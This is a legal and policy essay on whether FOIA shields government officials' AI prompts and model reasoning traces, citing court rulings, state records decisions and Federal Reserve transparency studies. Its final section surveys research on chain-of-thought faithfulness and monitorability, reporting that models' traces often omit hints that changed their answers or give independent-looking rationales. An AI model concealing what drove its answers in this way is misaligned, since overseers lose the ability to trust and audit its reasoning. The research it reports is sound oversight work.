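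Fagan's comparison is mostly about whether an agency should volunteer the information. FOIA applies when someone requests it, and an agency cannot refuse on the ground that officials don't usually mention their searches. His point about successive prompts is more useful to HUD, but people also refine searches of a parts catalog, so repetition matters legally only if the changes from one prompt to the next reveal a developing view about policy.

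No court appears to have ruled on these withholdings. In an answer filed on January 30, 2026, the U.S. Office of Personnel Management (2026) and the other three agencies in the October lawsuit admitted that they hadn't decided on the requests when Democracy Forward sued. They denied withholding anything improperly and reserved the right to rely on exemptions. A ruling on October 14, 2026 concerned different AI records, the "data cards" for the Internal Revenue Service's models. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Decisions Overview* reports that the judge ruled partly for each side and that the agency had invoked the exemption for law enforcement techniques. Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026) describes a lawsuit over senior military officials' use of generative AI that could be a further test.

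### The argument from candor

The critics' case against shielding traces is short enough to set out in full:

1. The deliberative process privilege exists to protect candor.
2. Only people can become less candid because they fear disclosure.
3. No person wrote the trace.
4. So the privilege doesn't cover the trace.

HUD's list mentions prompts and inputs, and none of the published file names suggests a reasoning trace. But the argument is strongest for traces because, unlike prompts, they weren't written by a person.

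A recent ruling on DOGE's termination of humanities grants supports the claim that the privilege exists to protect candor. In *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon (2026) ordered the government to hand over 96 disputed documents. She wrote that the privilege rests on the premise that secrecy encourages candid discussion and so improves decisions, and that it "applies only where its underlying rationale is genuinely implicated". Someone requesting a trace could quote that sentence. But McMahon is a trial judge in New York, so her ruling doesn't bind the court in Washington where Democracy Forward filed the October lawsuit, and it concerned emails and drafts that the government's opponents wanted as evidence.

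Courts have also justified the privilege as a way to prevent premature disclosure and public confusion, and neither concern depends on anyone's candor. The concern about premature disclosure mostly ends when the agency announces its decision, but confusion can arise at any time. A newspaper might report that the agency considered inspections every three years when no official had read the part of the trace that mentions them. Readers are arguably more likely to make that mistake with a trace than with a staff memo, because a memo has an author whose rank they can look up.

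But the agency can reduce the confusion by stating, when it releases the trace, that no official wrote or endorsed it. If it also says that nobody read the three-year passage, it will struggle to explain how the passage was part of its deliberations. The confusion argument is stronger for a trace that officials read and rejected. Even then, the agency has to show that it reasonably foresees harm from this particular release, and a general worry that readers may misunderstand AI is unlikely to be enough.

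It's hard to dispute that only people can become less candid out of fear of disclosure. A model has no superior to offend or promotion to lose. Its developer could train it to generate blander traces if outsiders were going to read them, but that would be the company's decision, and the privilege protects the candor of people advising the agency.

But releasing text that a person didn't write can still deter her. Suppose the analyst asks for the strongest case against her boss's favorite proposal. If the trace opens by restating the task, as traces often do, anyone who reads it will know what she asked. If she expects that, she may not ask. So the argument also needs the premise that releasing the trace wouldn't expose what anyone at the agency said or thought. That premise is true of a passage in which the model adds up inspection costs, but not of the sentence in the heating trace about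 what the leadership wants.

### Whether a trace has a human author

No person wrote the trace, but officials can adopt a model's text as their own. If an analyst copies paragraphs from the trace into an email to her boss and says she agrees with them, she is giving advice. Releasing the email would expose her opinion just as if she had written the paragraphs herself. If she never opened the trace, she has given no such advice.

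An agency could also cite a later ruling by McMahon in the grant litigation to argue that a model's text is the government's own. DOGE employees had used ChatGPT to supply rationales for ending grants. The Miami Herald reports that she found no evidence that they had meaningfully reviewed whether the rationales made sense, and held that "One cannot treat ChatGPT and the government as distinct actors for constitutional purposes". The agency could argue that if the government is to blame for ChatGPT's text, it should also be able to claim privilege over it.

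That inference is weak. McMahon was deciding who is responsible for a decision, and an organization can be responsible for things that none of its members thought. An agency is responsible if its boiler explodes, but the boiler's temperature log isn't a record of the agency's opinions. Her finding that nobody properly reviewed the rationales also weakens an agency's case for shielding such text, because it suggests that people had stopped deliberating once the model took over.

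A better reply to the candor argument is that courts consider a document's function as well as its author. The Supreme Court called the test functional in the wildlife case, and the D.C. Circuit protected comments by a journal's outside reviewers because of their role in the agency's decisions. A trace that an assistant secretary reads before choosing between rescission and a compromise has the same role as a staff memo, so on this view it should have the same protection.

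The cases that extended the privilege to outsiders involved people who might have held back. The journal's reviewers, for example, could have softened their criticism if the scientist were going to read it. These cases show that the privilege can cover an adviser who isn't on the payroll, but not that it covers advice when no adviser exists. The computer-model cases are closer to this problem, and the judges in them mostly asked what the program's text or numbers would reveal about officials' thinking.

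The candor argument therefore justifies withholding only the passages that would expose something about a person. Without a human author, the usual reason for presuming that opinions in a document are privileged does not apply, so the agency should have to identify what each withheld passage would expose. In the heating trace, it could probably do that for the reference to the leadership, but it would struggle with an option that the model produced unprompted and that no official took up.

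A court that gives more weight to a document's role could reject this and protect everything that reads like advice to the assistant secretary. There is no binding authority either way. The burden of proof and the rule that courts read exemptions narrowly both favor the requester.

### Prompts have authors

Davisson is right that a computer isn't entitled to candor, but that doesn't rule out protecting prompts, because an official wrote or approved them and the privilege protects the person who writes. A legal pad isn't entitled to candor either, yet the Justice Department's guide says the privilege may protect a policymaker's notes to herself. An analyst who types that she suspects the cost estimates are padded is being candid, whether or not the recipient can appreciate it.

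Tori Noble, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told WIRED that the public often can't tell how officials are using these tools and that access to the prompts is the best way to find out. This is the main reason for seeking prompts, but it also gives agencies a reason to withhold them, since prompts show most directly what officials were trying to do. The Second Circuit likewise located any subjective views in the input files of the EPA's OMEGA model. The privilege therefore applies more strongly to prompts than to traces, and a rule that released every prompt and withheld every trace would reverse that order.

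Not every prompt reveals a candid view, and a 2026 ruling in Washington offers a way to identify those that do. According to *Court opinion issued May 6, 2026* (Blutstein, 2026), the judge in *Welter v. Department of the Air Force* let the Air Force withhold questions, advice and discussion about how to proceed with a child abuse investigation. But the judge held that it had wrongly redacted plain facts and orders from superiors to subordinates, because "directions to deliberate" aren't themselves deliberation.

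Most prompts combine orders with deliberation. "Draft a notice rescinding the heating rule" is an order, and it would be hard to call it deliberation merely because software carried it out. "Would tenants' groups have a good case if we dropped inspections entirely?" is a question that reveals the writer's doubt. The analyst's prompt in the heating file orders a memo and adds a remark about the leadership. Following *Welter*, the agency could delete the remark and release the order.

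HUD's withheld "prompt directory" sounds more like a set of instructions than a set of questions, especially if staff ran the same prompts on one rule after another. HUD would have a stronger case for withholding earlier drafts of those prompts, which may be what it meant by another label, "draft of AI prompt".

HUD has already released comparable instructions written for its employees. Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions* describes an email thread from May and June 2025 in which Langmack forwarded an unredacted guide to the "deregulation goal", with instructions for staff on working through spreadsheets in which "the system" had marked provisions for elimination. HUD would have to explain why similar instructions to a model can't also be public.

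Two of HUD's other claims depend more on who was involved than on the use of AI. The presidential communications privilege generally covers only the president and close advisers, so Davisson told WIRED that HUD's use of it raises "questions about where the prompts may have come from". Harper thinks the likely source was DOGE's main office, which treats its records as presidential. HUD also cited attorney-client privilege for some documents. In the grant case, McMahon rejected a similar claim for emails with DOGE's lawyers because nothing authorized them to represent other agencies. One of those lawyers, when asked to look at a press release, had asked whether the humanities agency's own general counsel had seen it. HUD would face the same objection if its documents involved DOGE's lawyers rather than its own.

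### State decisions on chatbot logs

State officials have already ruled on requests for whole chat histories, and two of them mostly favored secrecy. In Kentucky, a requester asked for the ChatGPT histories of the Louisville mayor's office, arguing that typing into ChatGPT was a conversation with an outside entity. The Kentucky Attorney General's office disagreed in *25-ORD-365* (2025), treating ChatGPT as a software tool and the employees' inputs as notes, like jottings on a yellow pad.

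The office needed a different reason for the outputs, since no employee had written them. It relied on a city policy that requires a person to review everything an AI tool generates. It reasoned that this policy makes every output a preliminary draft rather than the city's final action. A footnote adds that an output could be final in a place without such a policy.

This makes secrecy depend on what the policy requires, when it should depend on what employees did. SweetREX also came with a promise that staff would make the final decisions, and the humanities grants show that people can act on a model's rationale without properly reviewing it. Federal courts look at how an agency actually reaches decisions, so a written policy would be some evidence for HUD but shouldn't settle the matter. Kentucky's law also gives agencies more protection, because it explicitly exempts notes and preliminary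 drafts, while FOIA has no exemption for notes as such.

Pennsylvania reached a similar result in February 2026, according to WPSU's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials’ AI conversations may be limited* (2026). The public radio station WITF had asked more than two dozen state agencies for ChatGPT logs. The governor's office called the logs personal working papers and "internal, predecisional deliberations", and the state's Office of Open Records largely agreed. Media lawyer Melissa Melewsky stressed that each log is presumed public until an agency proves otherwise.

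The one log WITF received from the state's pilot program is fairly innocuous. An employee asked for a summary of an article on zoning reform, then for more detail and whether other states had succeeded with it. The governor's housing plan later contained similar proposals. His administration said the summary "did not meaningfully influence decision-making". That may well be true, but an agency that says this about one chat will find it awkward to withhold a similar one as part of its decision process.

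In Washington state, a reporter for the station KNKX obtained thousands of pages of local officials' ChatGPT conversations. The officials had used it for everyday tasks such as answering constituents' emails, writing social media posts and drafting funding letters. Much of this would fit the federal privilege poorly even if people had written all of it, since the D.C. Circuit has refused to protect routine choices that have little to do with policy. An agency that withholds entire chat histories will usually withhold a lot of this routine material.

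### Rulings on other privileges

In 2026 several courts also decided whether people can keep their chatbot conversations from the other side in a lawsuit. The privileges involved have different purposes, but the courts had to settle whether using a model is more like talking to someone or writing something down.

In *United States v. Heppner*, a federal court in New York treated an exchange with a machine as talking to someone. A criminal defendant had used Anthropic's model Claude to work on his defense. According to NAAG (2026), the association of state attorneys general, he couldn't use a doctrine that extends attorney-client privilege to outside experts who help a lawyer give advice, because he had consulted Claude on his own initiative. Anthropic's terms allowed it to disclose material in legal disputes, which undermined his claim to confidentiality. The court also refused to protect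 the material as work product, meaning material prepared for litigation.

A federal court in Michigan took the other view in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. Sohyon Warner, who was representing herself in an employment discrimination case, had used ChatGPT to prepare her filings, and the defendants demanded the logs. The court refused to order their release. It held that the logs were work product and that ChatGPT was a tool, so Warner hadn't given up that protection by typing her thoughts into it.

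The Texas Business Court also protected a plaintiff's ChatGPT conversations as work product and expressly rejected the reasoning in *Heppner*, according to Mondaq's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts*. The state's rule covers material prepared for trial "by or for a party", and the court thought those words plainly included the conversations. But it ordered the plaintiff to disclose any discovery materials shared with ChatGPT, an approach it took from another recent case, *Morgan v. V2X*.

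An agency would prefer the view that a model is a tool, because that view would support treating the analyst's prompts as her own notes and would answer the objection that she had disclosed them to an outside company. The confidentiality problem in *Heppner* is also less serious for an agency whose contract restricts what the developer can do with its data.

The same view, that the model is only a tool, gives less support for shielding the trace. Work product doctrine protects what a party prepares for a lawsuit so that opponents can't take advantage of it. The Texas rule doesn't depend on whether the material contains anyone's opinion, so the court could protect a whole conversation without deciding whether ChatGPT had an opinion. The deliberative process privilege, however, requires an opinion or recommendation, so an agency that treats the model as a tool still has to say whose opinion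 the trace contains.

If the model instead counts as an adviser the analyst consulted, that adviser comes from outside the government. The agency would then need a court to accept the model as a consultant. *Heppner* makes that harder because the court declined to treat Claude like an expert working for the defendant's lawyer. The court's reason was that no lawyer had asked the defendant to use Claude, so an agency that directs its staff to consult a model could distinguish the case.

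The limit in the Texas order is easier to apply here, because the heating agency can't make its cost table privileged by attaching it to a prompt either.

The work-product rulings apply almost directly to government users who, like Warner, are preparing for litigation, because Exemption 5 includes that privilege as well. If the tenants' group threatens to sue and an agency lawyer asks a model to find the weaknesses in the rescission, the agency could cite Warner's case to protect the exchange without having to prove that the model deliberated. It couldn't use the case to protect the analyst's original request, which she made to help decide whether landlords should have to inspect their heating every year.

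## Whether disclosure makes officials less candid

Even if an agency shows that a prompt or trace is predecisional and deliberative, it can't withhold the text unless it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects. Congress added this condition in the FOIA Improvement Act of 2016, for requests made after June 30 of that year. When agencies invoke the deliberative process privilege, the harm they usually claim is that officials will be less frank if they expect the public to read what they write. Evidence can support or weaken this prediction about behavior.

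### What courts accept as foreseeable harm

The D.C. Circuit applied the condition in 2020 in *Machado Amadis*. According to Justia's *Machado Amadis v. United States Department of State* (2020), the requester wanted to know why the government had refused him a visa. Part of the dispute concerned the Justice Department's "Blitz Forms", on which staff lawyers recommend to their superiors how to handle FOIA matters. The court held that an agency must show that release "would" chill future discussions, not just that it "could", and found that the department had done so. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which supported the requester along with 36 media organizations, says in *Machado Amadis v. Department of Justice* that the opinion only briefly touched on the new standard.

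The committee was a plaintiff in the next important case. In 2007 an FBI agent posed as an Associated Press employee to trick a student who was emailing bomb threats to his school. The student clicked a link to a fake article, which installed software that revealed his location. When the tactic became public in 2014, news organizations requested the FBI's records about it.

In *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. Federal Bureau of Investigation*, Judge Millett (2021) explained why Congress had changed the law. A House report had called the deliberative process privilege "the most used privilege and the source of the most concern regarding overuse". Congress wanted agencies to name the harm from disclosure and link it to specific information in the record, not just cite a fear of embarrassment.

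The FBI had defended all its deliberative withholdings with two general paragraphs, in which it claimed that employees would be "less candid and more circumspect" if they knew the public would see their preliminary opinions. Millett rejected this as boilerplate and noted that the FBI had used much the same wording in a 2008 case, long before the law changed. The government therefore lost on the drafts of an inspector general's report about the affair, even though they were clearly privileged.

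But the court let the FBI withhold emails about its director's letter to the *New York Times* and about changing its undercover policy, even though the same weak paragraphs covered those emails. The court thought the harm was obvious because officials were discussing sensitive undercover tactics during a public controversy.

In *Amara Emuwa v. DHS* (Katsas, 2024), the D.C. Circuit found a fuller explanation sufficient. Asylum officers interview applicants and write assessments that recommend a decision to their supervisors. The immigration agency had released the facts in four of these assessments but withheld the analysis. Its chief FOIA officer, Cynthia Munita, explained who wrote the assessments and how supervisors used them. She predicted that officers "would temper their discussions" if their views became public, and that applicants could use the analysis to fabricate better evidence.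 The court let her address the four assessments together because they were alike.

Munita's prediction about candor was much like the FBI's, but she tied it to one kind of record and gave reasons specific to asylum cases. The opinion cites no evidence that officers had ever become more guarded. The applicants alleged that the government had regularly released such assessments between 1998 and 2005. That might have provided a test, but the record contained fewer than ten examples, and Katsas thought the old practice had little bearing on asylum cases today. So in practice the rule requires agencies to be specific but not to prove that a chilling effect exists.

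### A declaration for the heating file

If the housing agency wanted to withhold parts of the analyst's prompt and the model's trace, it would have to explain the harm from each separately. In outline, its declaration would need to cover these points:

| Point to cover | Prompt | Raw trace |
|---|---|---|
| Text withheld | The remark about what the leadership wants | The sentence repeating that remark, and the passage on inspections every three years |
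| Origin and use | An analyst wrote it while preparing advice for an assistant secretary | A model generated it, so the agency must say who read it and what they did with it |
| What release would expose | The analyst's view of her superiors' wishes | The same remark, and possibly that she had asked about a compromise |
| Who would behave differently | Analysts, who would leave out such context or avoid unwelcome questions | The same analysts, if the passage reveals what they wrote |
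| What the agency has released | The order to draft a memo and the documents attached | The arithmetic and the finding about complaints |

The agency could probably defend what it withholds from the analyst's prompt. Like the asylum officers, she was a junior official helping a senior one decide, and the declaration withholds only one sentence. It wouldn't matter much if the agency's security staff could read her prompts, because other immigration and law enforcement agencies sometimes saw the asylum assessments. But the agency couldn't use the same explanation for the standing instructions, which a team wrote to apply to every case. It would have to put those in a separate category and explain why releasing them would make anyone less frank.

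Withholding the trace is harder to defend. If the analyst never asked about inspections every three years and nobody read the passage, it's unclear whose behavior its release would change. In the FBI case, the inspector general's office claimed that disclosure would confuse the public, and Millett counted that claim among the boilerplate. To make the same argument here, the agency would have to describe a particular misunderstanding that a disclaimer wouldn't prevent, such as landlords skipping inspections because they believe the three-year option is in force.

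An agency might also copy Munita's argument about fraud. HUD, for example, could say that recipients would learn from its grant-spending tool's traces which invoices look suspicious. But in the asylum case, the concern about fraud supported the privilege because it would make officers more guarded with their supervisors. A model wouldn't become more guarded for that reason, so HUD would do better to rely on the exemption for law enforcement techniques, if it applies.

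### What happened when the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

Courts have mostly treated the chilling effect as common sense. In the Klamath River case, the Supreme Court called it an "obvious realization" that officials won't speak candidly if any remark might become public. Economists could test the idea because the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, abruptly changed its disclosure rules in 1993.

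Staff of the Fed's Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write minutes, and members believed the staff erased the tapes afterward. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, most members learned that typed transcripts still existed. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the committee, had warned Congress that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The Fed soon agreed to publish the transcripts with a five-year delay, and members expected it to do the same for future meetings. Researchers can therefore compare how the same people talked before and after they knew the public would read their words.

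In the Greenspan years, members formally dissented in 7.5% of votes, but Meade found that they disagreed about interest rates in roughly 30% of internal discussions. Meade and Stasavage (2004), in *Publicity of debate and the incentive to dissent*, found that after 1993 members became less willing to voice disagreement about both current interest rates and the likely direction of future policy.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, looked for benefits as well as costs. They compared the four years before the change with the four years after it, for the 19 members who were serving at the time. They also separated two parts of each meeting. In the first, members present views on the economy that they have prepared over several weeks. In the second, they respond to the chair's proposal for interest rates, so the discussion is more spontaneous.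 These are the average changes for each member:

| Measure | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Up 9.5% | Up 30% |
| Statements | No clear change | Down 16% |
| Questions | No clear change | Down 29% |
| Numbers cited | Up 53% | Up 45% |

Members gave longer, more technical speeches and questioned each other less. That looks a lot like what Greenspan feared, at least in the policy discussion. But the economy was also different, and the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, which may have removed some short remarks.

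To deal with this, Hansen and colleagues compared newcomers with veterans. Newcomers have less established reputations, so they should react more if members are worried about how they will look. The comparison used this equation:

*yᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + η·Expᵢₜ + φ·(Afterₜ × Expᵢₜ) + εᵢₜ*

Here *y* is a measure such as the number of questions that member *i* asked at meeting *t*. The term *α* accounts for each member's usual habits, and *δ* for anything that affected everyone at a meeting, such as a recession. *Exp* is the member's years of experience at the Fed, *After* is 1 once members knew about the transcripts and 0 before, and *ε* is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The important number is *φ*, which measures how much the effect of experience changed after 1993.

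Newcomers cut back on questions in the policy discussion more than colleagues with 20 more years of experience did, by an extra 52% of the earlier average. For statements, the extra fall was 34%. Newcomers also became slightly more likely to go along with the chair, according to a measure that infers dissent from the topics members talk about. When Hansen and colleagues used Meade and Stasavage's record of spoken dissent instead, the result pointed the same way but wasn't statistically significant. The evidence that newcomers participated less is therefore stronger than the evidence that they hid disagreement.

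Newcomers also seem to have prepared better. They cited more numbers in both parts of the meeting and raised a wider range of topics when discussing the economy. After 1993, the topics they raised better predicted what other members, including Greenspan, would discuss later. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the benefit from preparation was probably at least as large as the harm from conformity.

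That conclusion is less well supported than the findings about questions and numbers. A newcomer who sticks to the common agenda will also sound more like everyone else at the next meeting, so some of the apparent influence could be conformity. The study also doesn't show that the Fed set better interest rates. LSE's *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations* (2017) describes other research on the committee, which found that publication probably changed how members talked to each other but had no lasting negative effect on how much they deliberated.

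### Whether the debate moved elsewhere

A transcript can't show what members said to each other before the meeting. Calomiris (2020) argues that Fed officials negotiate embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting, so the disagreements don't appear in the votes. The Fed's governors, who work in Washington, cast 208 dissenting votes between 1957 and 2013, but only four after 1993. The presidents of the regional banks cast 72 from 1994 to 2013. The drop in governors' dissents fits the timing of the publication of transcripts, but that doesn't show that publication caused it.

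Greenspan met governors individually before meetings. To check whether these conversations explained their results, Hansen and colleagues left out every governor except the chair, and the main effects became stronger. Private conversations with governors therefore can't account for the change in how the regional presidents spoke. But some of the real debate may still have moved outside the meetings.

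The Bank of England tried to preserve spontaneous debate in its meetings. Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, reviewed its practices in 2014, and the bank now leaves the first day of its policy meetings out of its published transcripts. Eight years after a meeting, it publishes the transcript of the second day, when members read out prepared explanations of their positions. Hansen and colleagues thought this made sense, since publishing prepared statements encourages better preparation and does little to discourage debate.

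Warsh has since become chairman of the Fed. In an interview described in Reuters' *Curbing release of Fed meeting transcripts may improve debate* (2026), he proposed a similar division at the Fed because officials "do not want to appear wrong with the benefit of hindsight" and so hedge their views. Reuters' *Fed's Warsh flags new tasks forces to study Fed operations* (2026) reports that in June he set up five task forces, including one on communications, and hoped most would finish by year-end.

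### The argument over the chilling effect

Defenders of secrecy are right that publication can suppress useful discussion. Greenspan worried about losing "half-thought-through" ideas, and people often need to say a bad idea aloud to see what's wrong with it. Donald Kohn, a former Fed vice chair who worked on the transcript question as a staff member, told Reuters that publication impeded discussion "to some extent". He added that officials came better prepared because they relied more on written statements.

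Sarah Binder, a political scientist who has written a history of the Fed and politics, told Reuters that people would grow suspicious if the Fed turned off its recorder, particularly while President Trump is seeking more influence over it. The overuse that Congress complained of in 2016 is a separate objection to secrecy, since it concerns records that agencies could safely release.

Both sides can cite the Fed studies, and which side they help more depends on what counts as harm. If the harm is to the quality of agency decisions, a requester can argue that better preparation may outweigh some lost candor. But Katsas described the chilling of candid advice as "the precise harm" that the privilege seeks to prevent. On that reading, an agency that shows its staff would speak less freely has met the test, even if they would also prepare better.

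The studies also can't show how much the privilege itself helps. Before 1993, Fed members spoke freely because most of them thought no transcript would survive, not because they trusted a legal rule to keep it secret. If an agency stores an official's words, then even if it promises to claim the privilege, a court might order their release, an inspector general might read them, or a colleague might leak them. Shielding a record from FOIA may therefore restore only some of the candor that people have when they believe no record exists.

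### What officials might do with AI

The Fed studies measured how senior officials talk in meetings, so applying their findings to AI prompts is an inference. The fall in questions at the Fed is the closest parallel to what might happen with prompts. An analyst can ask a model what a term in her own rulebook means without looking ignorant to her colleagues, but she may hesitate if the public can read the question. New staff would probably be the most cautious, as newcomers at the Fed were.

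The effect on analysts' prompts may differ from the 29% fall at the Fed. Fed members knew that the public would eventually read their words under their own names. An analyst knows only that somebody might request one of her prompts, perhaps among thousands, and that the agency might delete her name. That should make the effect weaker. But a request could succeed within months instead of five years, while she still has the same boss.

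Disclosure could also improve some prompts. An analyst who expects outsiders to read her work might attach the full cost table and ask for the best case on both sides, instead of asking only for reasons to rescind the rule. This benefit is likely to be greatest for standing instructions, which are more like the prepared statements at the Fed. Staff write them in advance, have time to revise them and use them on many cases. Concern about candor is therefore a stronger reason to withhold one-off questions than standing instructions.

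Officials can also avoid disclosure altogether. An analyst worried about a records request can ask a chatbot the same question through a personal account on her phone. The D.C. Circuit's private-email ruling might still make the chat an agency record, but the FOIA office is unlikely to find a chat it doesn't know about. An agency could also switch off its logs. In both cases the public loses the prompt and the trace, and the agency may lose them too. This gives agencies a practical argument for protecting some prompts, since logs preserve more evidence when staff are willing to use the logged system. The argument for protecting everything is weaker, because an agency can forbid personal accounts and keep its logs on.

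A direct test would compare officials' prompts before and after they learned that the public could obtain them. Washington state would be a good place to try this because local officials' ChatGPT conversations have already become public there. Researchers could count how many questions each official asked, how often they asked for opposing arguments, and whether they used their official accounts less after the conversations became public. Researchers would also need to compare these officials with officials elsewhere, because the models and people's habits were changing at the same time.

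Publication changed how Fed members spoke because they had reputations to protect, so the findings apply to a reasoning trace only if releasing it would reveal something about the analyst who used the AI. In that case, she might stop saving traces or ask only for the final answer. Otherwise, she has little reason to ask fewer questions, though release might lead her to read the trace before sending the memo to her boss.

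## How well a trace reveals the grounds of an answer

The case for releasing a trace assumes that overseers can learn from it why the system answered as it did. In the heating trace, the model recommends rescinding the rule because of its cost, but it also mentions the analyst's remark that the leadership wants the rule gone. The tenants' group couldn't tell from reading all eleven pages whether the model would have recommended rescission without that remark.

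### How researchers test faithfulness

A trace is faithful to the extent that its steps match the process that produced the answer. Researchers can rarely observe that process directly. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains that they usually look for inconsistencies in the model's behavior instead. In the most common test, they change something in the prompt that might affect the answer. If the answer changes, they check whether the trace mentions what they changed.

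*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the first part of this test. The researchers asked the model Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). Given the numbers 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model described the range as 2 to 9. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's two inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, which showed that the names "max" and "min" had misled it. The researchers needed many runs because a single changed answer could be due to chance.

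The model ran without a reasoning trace, but a faithful one would have mentioned the names. If the trace had only worked through some arithmetic to reach 9, it would have been unfaithful, however careful it looked.

Anyone who had the heating prompt and access to the same model could delete the remark about the leadership and compare 30 runs of the edited prompt with 30 of the original. They could also test the reason the trace gives, using a method that *Position* (2026) describes formally. Given a prompt *p* and its trace *c*, researchers write a second prompt, *p′*, which changes a factor that *c* presents as decisive. If *c* was faithful, the answer to *p′* should change as *c* implies. For the heating memo, they might cut the price of an inspection from $180 to $5. If the model still recommended rescission in nearly every run, the original recommendation probably wasn't based on cost.

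### Results from planted hints

Most published figures come from tests in which researchers plant a hint. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice exam questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the answer. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that the trace acknowledged the hint in only 25% of those cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Traces that omitted the hint also tended to be longer, so an overseer shouldn't assume that a long trace is complete.

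Young repeated the test on 12 publicly downloadable models, which an agency could run on its own machines. The experiment used 498 questions and 41,832 runs, and hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. In those cases, the share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did.

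How often the models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. A "sycophancy" hint, which suggests that the user favors a particular answer, is the closest to the analyst's remark about her leadership. In their traces, the 12 models acknowledged 53.9% of the sycophancy hints that had changed an answer. If the same rate held for policy questions, traces would omit that kind of influence almost half the time.

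That figure is rough because it depends on how researchers decide whether a trace acknowledges a hint. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On sycophancy hints, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06 on the kappa scale, which is barely better than chance. The two FOIA lawyers who labeled the White House papers agreed with each other at 0.67 on the same scale.

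A simpler keyword count found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Keyword matching can't distinguish a passing mention of a hint from an admission that it changed the answer, so the 87.5% figure is probably too high. Even so, the gap is large enough that an agency that saved its models' answers but deleted the traces could lose most of the written evidence of what influenced those answers.

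### Ordinary questions and newer models

An exam question with a planted hint isn't much like a request for policy advice, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions without hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. An analyst might see this if she asked whether the heating rule costs more than it saves, and then asked in a new chat whether it saves more than it costs. If the model answered yes both times, at least one plausible trace would support a conclusion the model had reached some other way. Karvonen and colleagues also found unfaithful traces without planting hints when they applied their method to reasoning models.

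*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarizes research finding that reasoning models are more faithful than models without reasoning training, but far from perfect. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) tested two models by changing their internal activity. The researchers wrote a version of a problem in which one reasoning step came out differently, then copied the model's internal activity for that step into a run of the original problem. If the model used the step, its final answer should have switched to the one the altered step implied. By this stricter standard, the usual method of editing a trace's text overstated faithfulness. The more capable model did better, while the weaker model's stated steps stopped affecting its answers as the problems got harder.

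*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by about 40 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere, gives two reasons why traces can be informative. On hard enough problems, a model has to use its trace as working memory, so some of the reasoning must appear there. On easier problems, it may write out its reasoning anyway, but it doesn't have to. A ten-year cost projection takes many steps, so its trace probably contains much of the calculation. Deciding whether a grant application fits a political priority may take very few steps, so an agency can't count on the trace to reveal how the model decided.

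Recent models seem to write out less of the reasoning they don't need to write out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model read Astra's trace and tried to work out facts about Astra's behavior, such as whether a planted change had influenced the answer. Across most trace lengths, the second model did worse with Astra's traces than with those of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra's traces were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. On several tasks, the difference largely disappeared when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length.

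On a set of health questions called "Patient Opinion", the planted change still shifted Astra's answers, but the trace gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". An overseer should worry about this failure most, because such a trace reads like unbiased analysis. Yet Astra's final answers on those questions cited the planted material more often than Sol's did, the opposite of what Young's keyword count would suggest. An overseer therefore needs both the trace and the answer.

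Other evidence from 2026 also suggests that traces are becoming less dependable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports "weak evidence" that the model may be harder to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that stronger underlying models can do more reasoning without writing any of it down, which may partly explain the trend.

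Training pressure on traces can also make them less informative, for example when a developer rewards a model for reasoning that looks acceptable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training method with the opposite effect, which rewards traces for carrying information about the model's own output. The method made traces easier to monitor in all three of the models whose traces earlier training had degraded.

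### What an omission proves

These results make a trace weaker evidence for oversight, mostly when it leaves something out. If a trace mentions a remark about what the leadership wants, an overseer at least knows that the remark entered the model's working, but the overseer learns much less if the trace doesn't mention it.

Suppose an inspector general thinks there is a 50% chance that the remark changed the model's recommendation, then reads the trace and finds no mention of it. Assume for simplicity that a trace never mentions a remark that made no difference. If the model's traces reveal such an influence 25% of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did with hints, the chance that the remark mattered falls only to 43%:

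*(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.43*

If the traces reveal it 90% of the time, about the best rate in Young's experiment, the chance falls to 9%. So how much reassurance an omission gives depends on the model, and ranges from a fair amount to almost none. An agency that offers a clean trace as proof that its system ignored an improper consideration should have to show how often that model's traces reveal such considerations, preferably on similar questions.

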